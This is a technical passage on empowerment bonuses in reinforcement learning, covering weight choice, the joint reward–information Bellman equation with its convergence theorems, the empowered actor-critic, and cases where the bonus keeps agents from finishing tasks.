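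They tested this on four lifting tasks where the robot earns task reward only once the object is above a set height. Without a bonus, the learning algorithm earned almost nothing on the three tasks where they ran it. The combined bonus beat curiosity alone on all four tasks, most clearly with a cylinder and a sphere, which tend to roll away. Both agents had the curiosity reward, so the comparison is evidence that empowerment helped. However, the empowerment term was the mutual information achieved by the robot's own policy over one step, not the maximum that defines $E(s)$.

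Freezing the estimator keeps the bonus from changing during training. Garg and colleagues train theirs on recorded data before the task begins and never update it, so any errors are permanent. In one test, they kept the estimator's skills too close to the recorded behaviour, which near the ball was mostly dribbling. The estimated empowerment dropped exactly at the ball, where it should have peaked. Used as a frozen bonus, that estimate would discourage the agent from approaching the ball throughout training.

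### Choosing the weight

A small β can still produce a large total bonus, because the agent collects the bonus at every step. With β = 0.01, an agent that spends 1,000 steps in states with an average empowerment of 2 bits collects a total bonus of 20. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the bonus is 20 times as large. To keep the total bonus to a tenth of the goal reward, β would have to be 0.00005.

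The comparison should use the agent's discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, the same stream of bonuses is worth about 2 at the start of the episode, while a goal reward of 1 is worth 0.13 if it arrives at step 200 and less than 0.01 at step 500. Discounting shrinks a late goal reward much more than a bonus that starts immediately, so the ratio of bonus to goal reward can become worse than 20 to 1.

Leibfried and colleagues' bound on the combined value gives a ceiling that a designer can calculate before any training. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, one-step empowerment can contribute at most

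$$\frac{\beta\log|\mathcal{A}|}{1-\gamma}.$$

For five actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and β = 0.01 per nat, this is 1.6.

The bonus's effect on behaviour depends on how much the total bonus differs between policies. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps and β = 0.01, a policy that averages 2.0 bits gains only 1 point over a policy that averages 1.9 bits. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent gives up all the bonuses it could still have collected, and their total is the right figure to compare with the goal reward.

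The units of empowerment also matter, since a β of 0.01 per bit equals 0.0144 per nat. In continuous worlds, the assumed noise matters far more, and a published β means little without it. ACIE's transition model gives its predictions a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵. If the agent can place one variable uniformly anywhere in an interval of length 2, that control contributes about 10.8 nats of empowerment. With a standard deviation of 10⁻², it would contribute 3.9 nats. Two such variables at the lower noise level would exceed the clipping limit of 20, above which all states receive the same bonus.

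Dividing one-step empowerment by $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes its value the same in bits and nats. β is then the largest bonus the agent can receive in a single step.

Subtracting an average $c$ changes the total bonus over an episode of $T$ steps by $-\beta cT$, before discounting. This affects every policy equally if all episodes have the same length. If the agent can influence the length, the subtraction acts as a penalty of $\beta c$ per step, which discourages waiting but can also encourage the agent to end the episode early by failing. Garg and colleagues avoid this side effect when they subtract the average over their dataset, because they add the bonus to the policy's training objective rather than to the reward that accumulates over the episode.

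These calculations give a starting point, and the rest is trial and error. Garg and colleagues tried weights of 3, 10 and 30 for each combination of task and dataset. When a robot arm had to move a cube, 3 barely helped and 10 worked best, but with a noisier dataset for the same task, 30 worked best. In a maze, all three weights worked better than no bonus. These weights are much larger than ACIE's, partly because they apply to a different objective. The main results use the best weight in each case, so anyone who can try only one weight should expect a smaller benefit.

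### Early deep-learning attempts

The first attempts to use empowerment this way with deep networks date from 2018. In *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, Kumar (2018) added an empowerment bonus to the reward of a deep Q-network (DQN) and tested it on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A DQN estimates the value of each action with a neural network and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. A network with random, untrained weights compressed the screen to 64 numbers. A forward model predicted how these would change, and a second network estimated the mutual information between action and next state with the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Kumar used β = 0.1 and clipped the game's reward to between −1 and 1.

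The agent with the bonus consistently collected rewards in the first room and reached the second, while the agent without it never received one. This shows that the bonus can overcome sparse reward in at least one hard game. But Kumar compared it only with plain DQN, so another exploration bonus might have worked just as well.

A weakness of this design is that an exact version of the bonus would shrink as the agent's choices became more predictable, even in places where its control was unchanged. Kumar left out the maximization over action distributions and rewarded the mutual information under the agent's own policy, which can't exceed the uncertainty about the agent's next action. The game has 18 actions, so the ceiling is 4.17 bits for an agent that picks them equally often. It falls to 0.84 bits for one that takes its top-rated action on nine steps in ten and picks at random on the other.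 ACIE avoids this shrinkage by using a separate policy for empowerment.

In *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) proposed that curiosity and empowerment should share a forward model. Their agent moved through three connected rooms in a continuous world. In the first stage, it received a curiosity reward for reaching states that the model predicted badly, adjusted to favour states already partly known. Because this reward changed as the model learned, they rescaled it after every episode by its running mean and standard deviation.

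In the second stage, they used the finished model to approximate each state's empowerment as the spread of the predicted next states under random actions, minus the prediction error for the action the policy chose. An agent trained on this reward moved close to the doors, where it had the most options. The approximation measures distances instead of information, so a β in bits or nats would have no meaning.

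Magrans de Abril and Kanai never gave the agent both rewards at once, and they left adding a task reward to future work. Guided exploration also improved the shared model only modestly. With half its actions random, the best curious agent produced a model with a mean squared error of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for purely random exploration. Curiosity did better only when 90% of the actions were random, with an error of 0.55. Magrans de Abril and Kanai note that each episode started at a random place, which makes random exploration unusually effective.

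In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl, Kanai and colleagues (2021) trained two forward models, one with the agent's action as an input and one without, and used the difference between their prediction losses as the bonus. They added it to the task reward in small grid worlds where the only reward is 1 for completing the task, with hand-tuned weights between 0.0000125 and 0.0001. These weights are about as small as you would expect from the bonus's total over an episode, although a difference in loss is not an exact number of bits.

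The table gives the number of steps until an agent first solved the task reliably, averaged over ten runs. Runs in which the agent never solved it reliably count as ten million steps.

| Task | No bonus | Empowerment-like bonus | Curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 million | 0.67 million | 0.33 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 2.7 million | 1.2 million |
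| Fetch a key along a corridor | 0.25 million | 0.21 million | 0.28 million |

The gain in the first task was large, though curiosity did even better. The three agents didn't differ significantly in the second task. The empowerment-like bonus did best in the third, but the evidence that it beat having no bonus is weak. Massari and colleagues used a one-sided test, chose its direction after looking at the learning curves, and got a p-value of 0.041. With a two-sided test, the result would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

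Many other methods use empowerment to discover skills, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, and not to reward single actions.

It remains unclear how much of the exploration in these experiments is due to empowerment itself. Massari and colleagues discuss the idea that an agent needs an accurate model of the world to control it, so maximizing empowerment should also lead the agent to learn one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a case where it doesn't. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off a display, or skip the inspection and keep the display. The agent already knows how the display responds to its buttons.

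The agent has one bit of empowerment at every other step while the display is on, and none while it is off. Every policy that maximizes the empowerment reward therefore skips the inspection, even though inspecting would give the agent more information. If the task reward depended on knowing whether the alarm would ring, an empowerment bonus would reward the agent for not finding out.

Viteri and colleagues used exact empowerment, whereas the agents in the earlier experiments had to learn to estimate it. Some of the exploration in those experiments may have come from the estimate changing as the agent learned, an effect that would fade once the estimate settled.

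## Optimizing reward and empowerment in one Bellman equation

ACIE needs two policies, one to measure the agent's control and another to do the task. Leibfried and colleagues also proposed a joint objective, in which a single policy does both:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\alpha R(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\frac{p(a_t|s_{t+1},s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}\right)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the exact inverse dynamics model of $\pi$, so the average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the policy's actions and the next state. With natural logarithms, the agent therefore receives β for each nat of information that its action passes to the next state.

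β therefore sets the exchange rate between task reward and information. With α = 1, the agent gives up task reward whenever it loses less than β for each nat of information it gains. Catenacci Volpi and Polani call the approach Lagrangian-like because of this trade-off. Their own method instead sets a minimum for the task return.

### A reward that depends on the policy

With empowerment in the objective, the reward for an action depends on how often the agent takes it, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process. Suppose two actions lead to two different states. If the agent picks each action half the time, it receives log(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats for either one. If it picks one action 90% of the time, it receives only 0.11 nats for that action and 2.30 for the rare one, for an average of 0.33 nats. If it always picks the same action, it receives nothing.

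Under the joint objective, the value of an action depends on the probabilities of the other actions, so the best policy can't be found by comparing actions one at a time, as the ordinary Bellman equation does. An ordinary decision process with a finite number of states and actions has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Such a policy makes the information term in the joint objective zero, so the best policy for that objective is often random.

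The inverse dynamics model adds a circularity. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a|s',s)=\frac{P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_b P(s'|s,b)\,\pi(b|s)},$$

so the agent needs $\pi$ to work out $p$, and it needs $p$ to work out the reward that $\pi$ should maximize.

### Deriving the Bellman equation

Leibfried and colleagues break the circle by replacing $p$ with a free choice $q(a|s',s)$ and maximizing over that too. This leaves the problem unchanged because

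$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(a|s',s)}{\pi(a|s)}\right]=I_\pi(A;S'|s)-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Any $q$ other than the true inverse model therefore lowers the total.

With $q$ as a separate variable, the problem has a Bellman operator, a rule that turns one estimate of all the state values into a better one:

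$$B_\star V(s)=\max_{\pi,q}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\alpha R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\left[\beta\log\frac{q(a|s',s)}{\pi(a|s)}+\gamma V(s')\right]\right].$$

Both $\pi(\cdot|s)$ and $q(\cdot|s',s)$ belong to one state $s$, so the agent can solve this maximization for each state separately. This isn't possible in the closely related problem in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019), which penalizes the mutual information between the current state and the action. That penalty compares the policy in each state with its average over all states, so changing the policy in one state affects the penalty in every other. As a result, the standard convergence proofs don't directly apply.

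For a fixed $q$, the best policy follows from a short calculation. Collect everything except the $\log\pi$ term into a score for each action:

$$G(s,a)=\alpha R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\beta\log q(a|s',s)+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The agent has to maximize $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,[G(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a|s)]$ while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $G(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a|s)-\beta-\lambda=0$. Every action must therefore have the same value of $G-\beta\log\pi$, which means that

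$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{G(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{G(s,b)/\beta}}.$$

Substituting this back into the sum leaves $\beta\log\sum_a e^{G(s,a)/\beta}$. At the optimum, where $q$ is the inverse model $q^\star$ of the best policy, this gives the new Bellman equation:

$$V^\star(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log q^\star(a|s',s)+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}V^\star(s')\right]\right).$$

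The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. As β shrinks, the largest term dominates the sum and the equation approaches the ordinary Bellman equation.

### Two nested loops

The best policy depends on $q$ and the best $q$ depends on the policy, so the agent alternates between them. Value iteration for the joint objective has two levels:

1. Start with a value of 0 for every state.
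2. In each state, start with a policy that gives every action some probability. Compute $q$ from the policy by Bayes' rule, compute a new policy from $q$ by the exponential formula, and repeat until both settle.
3. Use the final $q$ to update the state's value, then return to step 2 with the new values.

The inner loop is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with task values added. Substituting Bayes' rule into the exponential formula shows this:

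$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi(a|s)\,\exp\left(d(s,a)+\frac{\alpha R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]}{\beta}\right),$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the action's score in the ordinary algorithm, which multiplies each probability by $e^{d}$ alone.

For example, suppose an agent in a single state has three actions. Actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ lead to the same next state and $a_3$ leads to another. The rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with γ = 0 and α = β = 1. The inner loop then runs as follows:

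| Round | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.350 | 1.051 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.083 | 0.307 | 1.181 |
| 3 | 0.681 | 0.034 | 0.285 | 1.257 |
| 5 | 0.724 | 0.005 | 0.271 | 1.305 |
| Limit | 0.731 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

In round 1, an observer who sees the shared next state can't tell $a_1$ from $a_2$, so $q$ gives each a probability of 1/2. The exponential formula then gives weights of $e/2$, $1/2$ and 1, which are normalized to get the probabilities in the table. In every round, the probability of $a_2$ relative to $a_1$ falls by another factor of $e$.

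The limit can be explained without the algorithm. Since $a_2$ leads to the same place as $a_1$ and gives less reward, the agent should never choose it. The other two actions, $a_1$ and $a_3$, lead to distinguishable outcomes with rewards 1 and 0, and their best probabilities are $e/(e+1)$ = 0.731 and $1/(e+1)$ = 0.269. At these probabilities, the reward plus the Blahut–Arimoto score is 1.313 for both $a_1$ (1 + 0.313) and $a_3$ (0 + 1.313), but only 0.313 for $a_2$.

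Entropy regularization, the method behind SAC, produces a different policy because it rewards the agent for the randomness of its actions, whatever their effects. The weights are then $e$, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The actions have 0.975 nats of entropy, but the next state carries only 0.517 nats of information about the action. The joint objective's policy has both a higher expected reward here (0.731 instead of 0.576) and more information (0.582 nats instead of 0.517).

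### What the theorems guarantee

Leibfried and colleagues prove two theorems for problems with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. According to the uniqueness theorem, exactly one set of values $V^\star$ satisfies $V^\star=B_\star V^\star$, and these are the optimal values of the joint objective.

The convergence theorem says how long value iteration takes to find them. Define

$$\eta=\alpha\max_{s,a}|R(s,a)|+\beta\log|\mathcal{A}|,$$

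which is the most that the agent can earn in one step. Starting from zero, and for any target error $\epsilon<\eta/(1-\gamma)$, every state's value is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after

$$i\;\ge\;\left\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}{\eta}\right\rceil$$

outer updates. With nine actions, rewards of at most 2 and α = β = 1, η is 4.20. An error of at most 0.01 then takes 177 updates at γ = 0.95, and 1,060 at γ = 0.99.

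The proof has three parts. When $q$ and $\pi$ are fixed, the reward and the information term are numbers attached to each state, so standard policy evaluation theory applies and the values are unique.

Next, they show that the inner loop finds the best pair. Neither step can lower the value, since each maximizes over one variable with the other fixed. The loop also can't get stuck at a poor local maximum, because the quantity it maximizes is concave in $\pi$ and $q$ together. After $M$ rounds starting from equal probabilities, the shortfall is at most $\beta\log|\mathcal{A}|/M$. In the three-action example, this bound is 0.22 after five rounds, and the actual shortfall is 0.008.

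The last part compares two different value estimates, $V$ and $W$. For any one pair of $q$ and $\pi$, the rewards and information terms are the same under both estimates and cancel. Only $\gamma$ times the average difference between $V(s')$ and $W(s')$ remains. Taking the maximum over pairs can't enlarge the gap, so

$$\|B_\star V-B_\star W\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|V-W\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any state. Each outer update therefore shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ. The initial error is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, and the iteration bound follows. Two different solutions can't both exist, since applying the operator would have to shrink the distance between them and also leave it unchanged.

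This argument applies beyond empowerment. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) shows the same shrinking property for a general class of decision processes in which the Bellman operator subtracts a function of the policy in the current state. However, that theory assumes the function is strongly convex, which makes the best policy in each state unique. The joint objective doesn't guarantee a unique best policy. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ both gave a reward of 1 in the example, the agent could divide the probability of 0.731 between them in any way without changing the value. The theorem therefore guarantees unique values, but many policies may achieve them.

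The iteration bound also assumes that the inner loop has converged before every outer update. If each inner loop stops up to δ short of its converged value, the errors can accumulate to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or 20δ at γ = 0.95. The number of operations is proportional to $iM|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$ for $i$ outer updates of $M$ inner rounds each. On a grid of 256 cells with nine actions, each inner round over the whole grid takes about 590,000 operations, unless the program skips impossible transitions.

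### Special cases and entropy regularization

Several older methods follow from the joint objective after a change to the weights or to $q$. Leibfried and colleagues list these:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| α = 1, β → 0 | Ordinary value iteration |
| α = 0, β = 1 | Pure empowerment: the discounted sum of one-step information |
| α = 0, β = 1, γ → 0 | The one-step empowerment $E(s)$ |
| Fix $q$ as the uniform distribution over actions | Entropy regularization, as in SAC |
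| Fix $q(a\mid s)$ as some reference policy | A penalty for departing from that policy |
| Restrict $q$ to one distribution $q(a)$ for all states, and optimize it | A penalty on the information between state and action, similar to Leibfried and Grau-Moya's |

The last three changes all stop $q$ from using the next state to infer the action. The log-ratio can then only be a penalty on average, so the agent no longer gets any reward for having an effect.

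Entropy regularization and the joint objective agree when every action leads deterministically to a different state. The next state then reveals the action with certainty, so $q^\star$ = 1 and its logarithm is zero. What remains of the information term is $-\log\pi(a|s)$, the usual entropy bonus, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V^\star(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{\alpha R(s,a)+\gamma V^\star(s'_a)}{\beta}\right),$$

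where $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Fixing $q$ as the uniform distribution gives the same equation, minus $\beta\log|\mathcal{A}|$ at every step. The two sets of values differ by the constant $\beta\log|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$ and the optimal policies are identical.

Empowerment differs from an entropy bonus wherever several actions lead to the same state. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can step in eight directions or stay, and a blocked move leaves it in place. On open floor, all nine actions lead to different cells, so the most information the agent can pass on through its actions is log 9 = 2.20 nats. In a corner, only three moves work, so there are four possible results and the maximum is log 4 = 1.39 nats. An entropy bonus is worth up to 2.20 nats in both places, so an agent with only that bonus would have no reason to leave the corner.

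It could even earn the full bonus in a place where its actions have no influence at all.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, test how much duplicate actions matter. They use the same log-ratio as the joint objective, but describe it as a way to avoid redundancy and don't mention empowerment. Their agent starts in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top left within 100 steps. It has one action each for moving up, down and left, and $n$ identical actions for moving right.

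With 35 copies, an agent that picks actions uniformly at random tries to go right 92% of the time and left less than 3% of the time. As $n$ grew, SAC stayed near its starting corner and failed to reach the goal. MinRed SAC, the version with the log-ratio, reached the goal by choosing some actions much more often than others.

On simulated robots, Baram and colleagues found a clear improvement over SAC when the robot earned task reward only after travelling a minimum distance. The two methods performed about equally when the robot earned reward for any progress. This fits the view that the log-ratio mainly improves exploration, which matters less when the task reward already guides the agent.

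In continuous worlds, two different actions rarely have exactly the same result, which might suggest that the joint objective is just entropy regularization again. It isn't quite. Suppose an action $a$ shifts one state variable by $ka$, plus a little noise with standard deviation σ. For small σ, the mutual information is approximately

$$h(A)+\log k-\log\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}\big),$$

where $h(A)$ is the entropy of the continuous action. The last term is the same everywhere, but $\log k$ depends on how strongly actions affect the next state. If the effect is ten times as strong in one state as in another, the agent earns an extra 2.3 nats per step there for equally random actions. An entropy bonus doesn't distinguish between the two states.

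### Value maps for different weights

Leibfried and colleagues ran value iteration on a 16 × 16 grid to see how the two weights change the values. The agent can step in eight directions or stay in place, and it earns a reward of 2 for reaching a goal in the lower left. Moves are deterministic and γ is 0.95.

With α = 0 and β = 1, the highest values are in the upper right, where the agent can reach many other cells, and the lowest are near corners and dead ends. With α = 1 and β = 0, values rise towards the goal. As the weights shift from empowerment to reward, the map changes from the first pattern to the second, and its peak moves to the other side of the grid.

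A second grid has two rooms joined by a door. A step takes the agent to the intended cell only 20% of the time, and otherwise lands it one cell off horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +1. With γ = 0.6, only the next few steps affect the values much. Pure empowerment gives high values to the middle of each room and the door, and low values to cells near walls, a dead end and the goal, where the episode ends.

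These maps use only one-step information, yet they identify places that are well connected over many steps because the Bellman equation adds up future information. The agent therefore doesn't have to consider whole action sequences.

The sum of one-step terms, though, differs from multi-step empowerment. In a deterministic world with no discounting, the sum's maximum is the logarithm of the number of distinct paths, while multi-step empowerment depends only on the number of distinct end points. An agent on open ground that can move in four directions or wait has 25 two-step paths (4.64 bits) but can end in only 13 cells (3.70 bits). The joint objective therefore also rewards wandering and returning to the same place.

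The sum can also miss control if the agent doesn't observe the full state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the agent picks 0 or 1 twice. It always sees 0 after the first pick, and after the second it sees whether the two picks differed. If the agent picks at random and doesn't remember its first pick, neither pick alone gives any information about the next observation, so both one-step terms are zero. Together the picks determine the final observation, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. Including the first pick in the state fixes this, because each pick then visibly changes the next state.

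### The empowered actor-critic

The two nested loops need a table of states and known transition probabilities. For simulated robots, Leibfried and colleagues replace the table with neural networks in a method called the "empowered actor-critic" (EAC). Its central quantity is the learned version of the information term for one action:

$$f(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[\log p(a|s',s)\big]-\log\pi(a|s),$$

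where $\hat P$ is a learned transition model. After every step in the environment, EAC stores the transition in a replay buffer, draws a batch of 256 past transitions, and makes one small update to each network:

| Network | How it learns |
|---|---|
| Action value $Q(s,a)$ | Reduces its squared distance from $\alpha r+\gamma V(s')$, using stored transitions |
| State value $V(s)$ | Reduces its squared distance from the average of $Q(s,a)+\beta f(s,a)$ over new actions from the current policy |
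| Policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ | Increases the average of $Q(s,a)+\beta f(s,a)$ |
| Inverse dynamics model $p(a\mid s',s)$ | Increases the log-probability of the policy's new actions, given the next states that $\hat P$ predicts for them |
| Transition model $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ | Increases the log-probability of the stored next states |

The task reward enters through $Q$, while the information term enters only through $V$ and the policy. $Q(s,a)$ therefore excludes the information from action $a$ but includes all the information expected from later actions.

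Replacing $f$ with $-\log\pi(a|s)$ and dropping the last two networks gives the original version of SAC. Like SAC, EAC trains two action-value networks and uses the lower estimate, since a single network tends to overestimate the value. It also computes the targets for $Q$ from a slowly updated copy of $V$, so the targets don't change too quickly.

EAC needs the transition model for the same reason as ACIE does. The updates for $V$ and the policy use actions that the agent never carried out, so the buffer doesn't contain their results.

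MinRed SAC avoids this by keeping the old actions. It stores the probability that the policy gave each action when it was taken, and multiplies the log-ratio by the current probability divided by the stored one. Baram and colleagues consider the need for this correction a drawback. If the old policy took an action 1% of the time and the current one takes it 50% of the time, that transition's bonus is multiplied by 50. A designer therefore has to choose between errors in a learned model and a bonus that can vary wildly between transitions.

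The theorems don't cover EAC. They assume finitely many actions, and the bound η contains $\log|\mathcal{A}|$, which is infinite when actions are continuous. EAC also never completes the inner loop, because it updates the policy and the inverse model only once each before the values change again.

The inverse dynamics model is also limited to a single bell curve over actions, squashed to fit the allowed range. If two very different actions lead to the same next state, the curve has to spread over both and everything in between. The estimated information is then too low, even with unlimited data.

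The choice of weights also complicates comparisons with SAC. EAC has the same weights as ACIE, so its β is 0.1, while the original SAC fixes the weight on entropy at 1. If Leibfried and colleagues kept that entropy weight in their SAC, which has the same reward scale as EAC, a nat of entropy in SAC counts ten times as much relative to task reward as a nat of information in EAC. A difference in performance could then come from EAC's smaller weight rather than its inverse dynamics model.

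### Control exercised and options in reserve

EAC rewards the agent only for the control it exercises, not for options it never uses. Suppose an agent has five actions that lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log 5 = 1.61 nats. One action is worth 0.1 more for the task than each of the others, and all five have the same future bonus.

With β = 0.01, the joint objective's optimal policy takes the best action 99.98% of the time and transmits about 0.002 nats. The bonus is then 0.00002 per step, whereas a bonus based on the state's empowerment would be 0.016 at the same β. With β = 0.1, the agent transmits 1.50 nats but takes the best action only 40% of the time and loses 0.06 of task value on average.

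The agent can earn the bonus without losing task reward when several actions are equally good for the task. On an open grid without diagonal moves, an agent whose goal lies up and to the right can often step in either of those directions without lengthening its route. Choosing between the two at random earns a bonus of 0.69 nats per step. In a corridor of the same length, only one action leads forward, so any random choice wastes time. The joint objective therefore favours routes with many equally good variations, and the agent has to keep varying its route to collect the bonus.

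This distinction matters if the bonus is meant to prepare the agent for a new goal. An agent can be well prepared even if it always does the same thing, as long as it could do otherwise. Such an agent would still receive ACIE's bonus, but under the joint objective it would have to act at random to receive any bonus.

Acting at random can also be pointless. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that can maximize an information reward by writing random symbols in a notebook. Each symbol is a choice that the robot can later read back, so with 32 symbols it receives log 32 = 3.47 nats per step. If the robot instead writes only what the task requires, and always knows what that is, it receives no information reward.

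## When keeping options open stops the agent from finishing

An empowerment bonus adds to the agent's return at every step, while many tasks give their reward once and then end the episode. If the bonuses add up to more than that reward, the best policy under the combined reward never finishes the task. More training can't fix this, because the agent is already maximizing the reward the designer gave it.

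### A hub and a goal

Suppose an agent is in a hub with 2 bits of empowerment. At each step it can wait there or enter a goal, which gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. The bonus is 2β for every step that begins in the hub. With γ = 0.9, leaving at once gives a return of 2β + 10, and staying forever gives

$$2\beta\,(1+0.9+0.81+\dots)=20\beta.$$

Leaving is better only if 18β < 10, so β has to be below about 0.56 per bit. For any goal reward $R$ and hub empowerment $E$, the condition is

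$$\beta<\frac{R(1-\gamma)}{\gamma E}.$$

The agent could also wait for a while and then leave. If it waits $n$ steps first, its return is

$$G_n=\frac{\beta E}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^n\left[R-\frac{\gamma\beta E}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The first term is the return from staying forever, and $n$ appears only in the factor $\gamma^n$. If the bracket is positive, waiting shrinks its contribution to the return, so the agent should leave at once. If the bracket is negative, each step of waiting raises the return, so the agent should never leave. At the threshold, where the bracket is zero, all choices are equally good. Leaving after a delay is therefore never strictly best, and a small increase in β can take the success rate from 100% to zero.

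A time limit changes this if the agent can observe how much time is left. Above the threshold, its best plan is then to wait until the last step to enter the goal, which earns both the bonuses and the reward.

The threshold falls quickly as γ rises. At γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 200β and the threshold is about 0.05. Designers often raise γ so that distant rewards count for more, but this also makes staying more attractive.

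If the bonus is the same all along the route, distance to the goal does not affect whether the agent finishes, because a longer route delays the goal reward and the loss of the bonuses equally. A poorly connected route, however, lowers the threshold that β must stay below for the agent to finish. On the map with the room and the two-cell corridor, with a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent at the corridor's mouth goes to the goal only if β is below 0.0445, while an agent next to the goal finishes if β is below 0.0494. At β = 0.047, the agent would therefore finish episodes that start beside the goal but never those that start in the room.

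A cost $c$ for every step, including the step into the goal, makes waiting less attractive. It reduces the hub's reward per step from $\beta E$ to $\beta E-c$, so the threshold becomes

$$\beta<\frac{R(1-\gamma)/\gamma+c}{E}.$$

For $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is about 1.06. If the penalty exceeds the bonus, the agent has no reason to wait, even without a goal reward. This was the case in Rasheed and colleagues' tool-use experiments.

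If the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, the agent keeps receiving a bonus for the goal state's empowerment $E_G$. Only the difference $E-E_G$ then matters, so the conflict disappears if the goal state is at least as empowered as the hub. The table compares these cases for a hub with 2 bits of empowerment and, where the episode continues, a goal state with 1 bit.

| What happens at the goal | Threshold for β at γ = 0.9 (per bit) | Threshold for β at γ = 0.99 (per bit) |
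|---|---|---|
| Reward of 10, episode ends | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| The same, with a cost of 1 per step | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| Reward of 10 once, agent stays at the goal | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Reward of 1 at every step, agent stays at the goal | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Reward of 10 once, agent can return to the hub | 11.1 | 10.1 |

The last threshold is high because the agent loses only one step's difference in empowerment when it visits the goal. The fourth hardly depends on γ because the task reward and the bonus both accumulate over time.

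The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where an agent infers a reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it survival bias. Algorithms implicitly give the terminal state a reward of zero, so positive rewards everywhere else discourage the agent from finishing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) corrects this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. With empowerment, the problem remains even in a bug-free program, because zero is the correct value for the terminal state rather than an accident of the implementation, as it is in imitation learning.

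### Control as an end in itself

An agent that maximizes task reward alone values an option only for the reward it may lead to. Suppose the hub's 2 bits come from four choices: waiting, entering the goal, and two other exits that end the episode without reward. The hub is worth 10 to this agent with or without the two useless exits. But closing them would reduce the hub's empowerment to 1 bit, which would double the threshold for β to 1.11. The useless exits therefore make an agent with the bonus less likely to enter the goal.

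A reward-maximizing agent will keep its options open if it expects to learn something. Suppose a reward of 10 is behind one of three equally likely exits, and the agent finds out which after one step. Choosing an exit immediately gives 3.33 on average, while waiting one step and then choosing gives 9, so the agent waits one step and leaves. The empowerment bonus would keep rewarding it for waiting after it had learned where the reward was.

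In a related result, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that an AI assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives the person vast influence over irrelevant details, even if another interface would let them achieve every goal they might have. The paper also reports simulations of random one-step environments designed to exclude this kind of failure. Even there, empowerment and two goal-based measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

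An object with many controllable settings can have the same effect as the hub. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that gets stuck on a switch because it is easy to manipulate and its effects are predictable. A dial with 32 settings gives 5 bits per step, which would lower the threshold in the hub example from 0.56 to 0.22. According to the paper, the problem probably can't be solved on the agent's side. It suggests adding limited energy to the environment, so that the agent's actions become less reliable as its energy runs low. The agent would then leave the dial, but perhaps only to recharge and come back. The paper's view seems too pessimistic when there is also a task reward. Potential-based shaping, for example, removes the incentive to stay without changing the environment.

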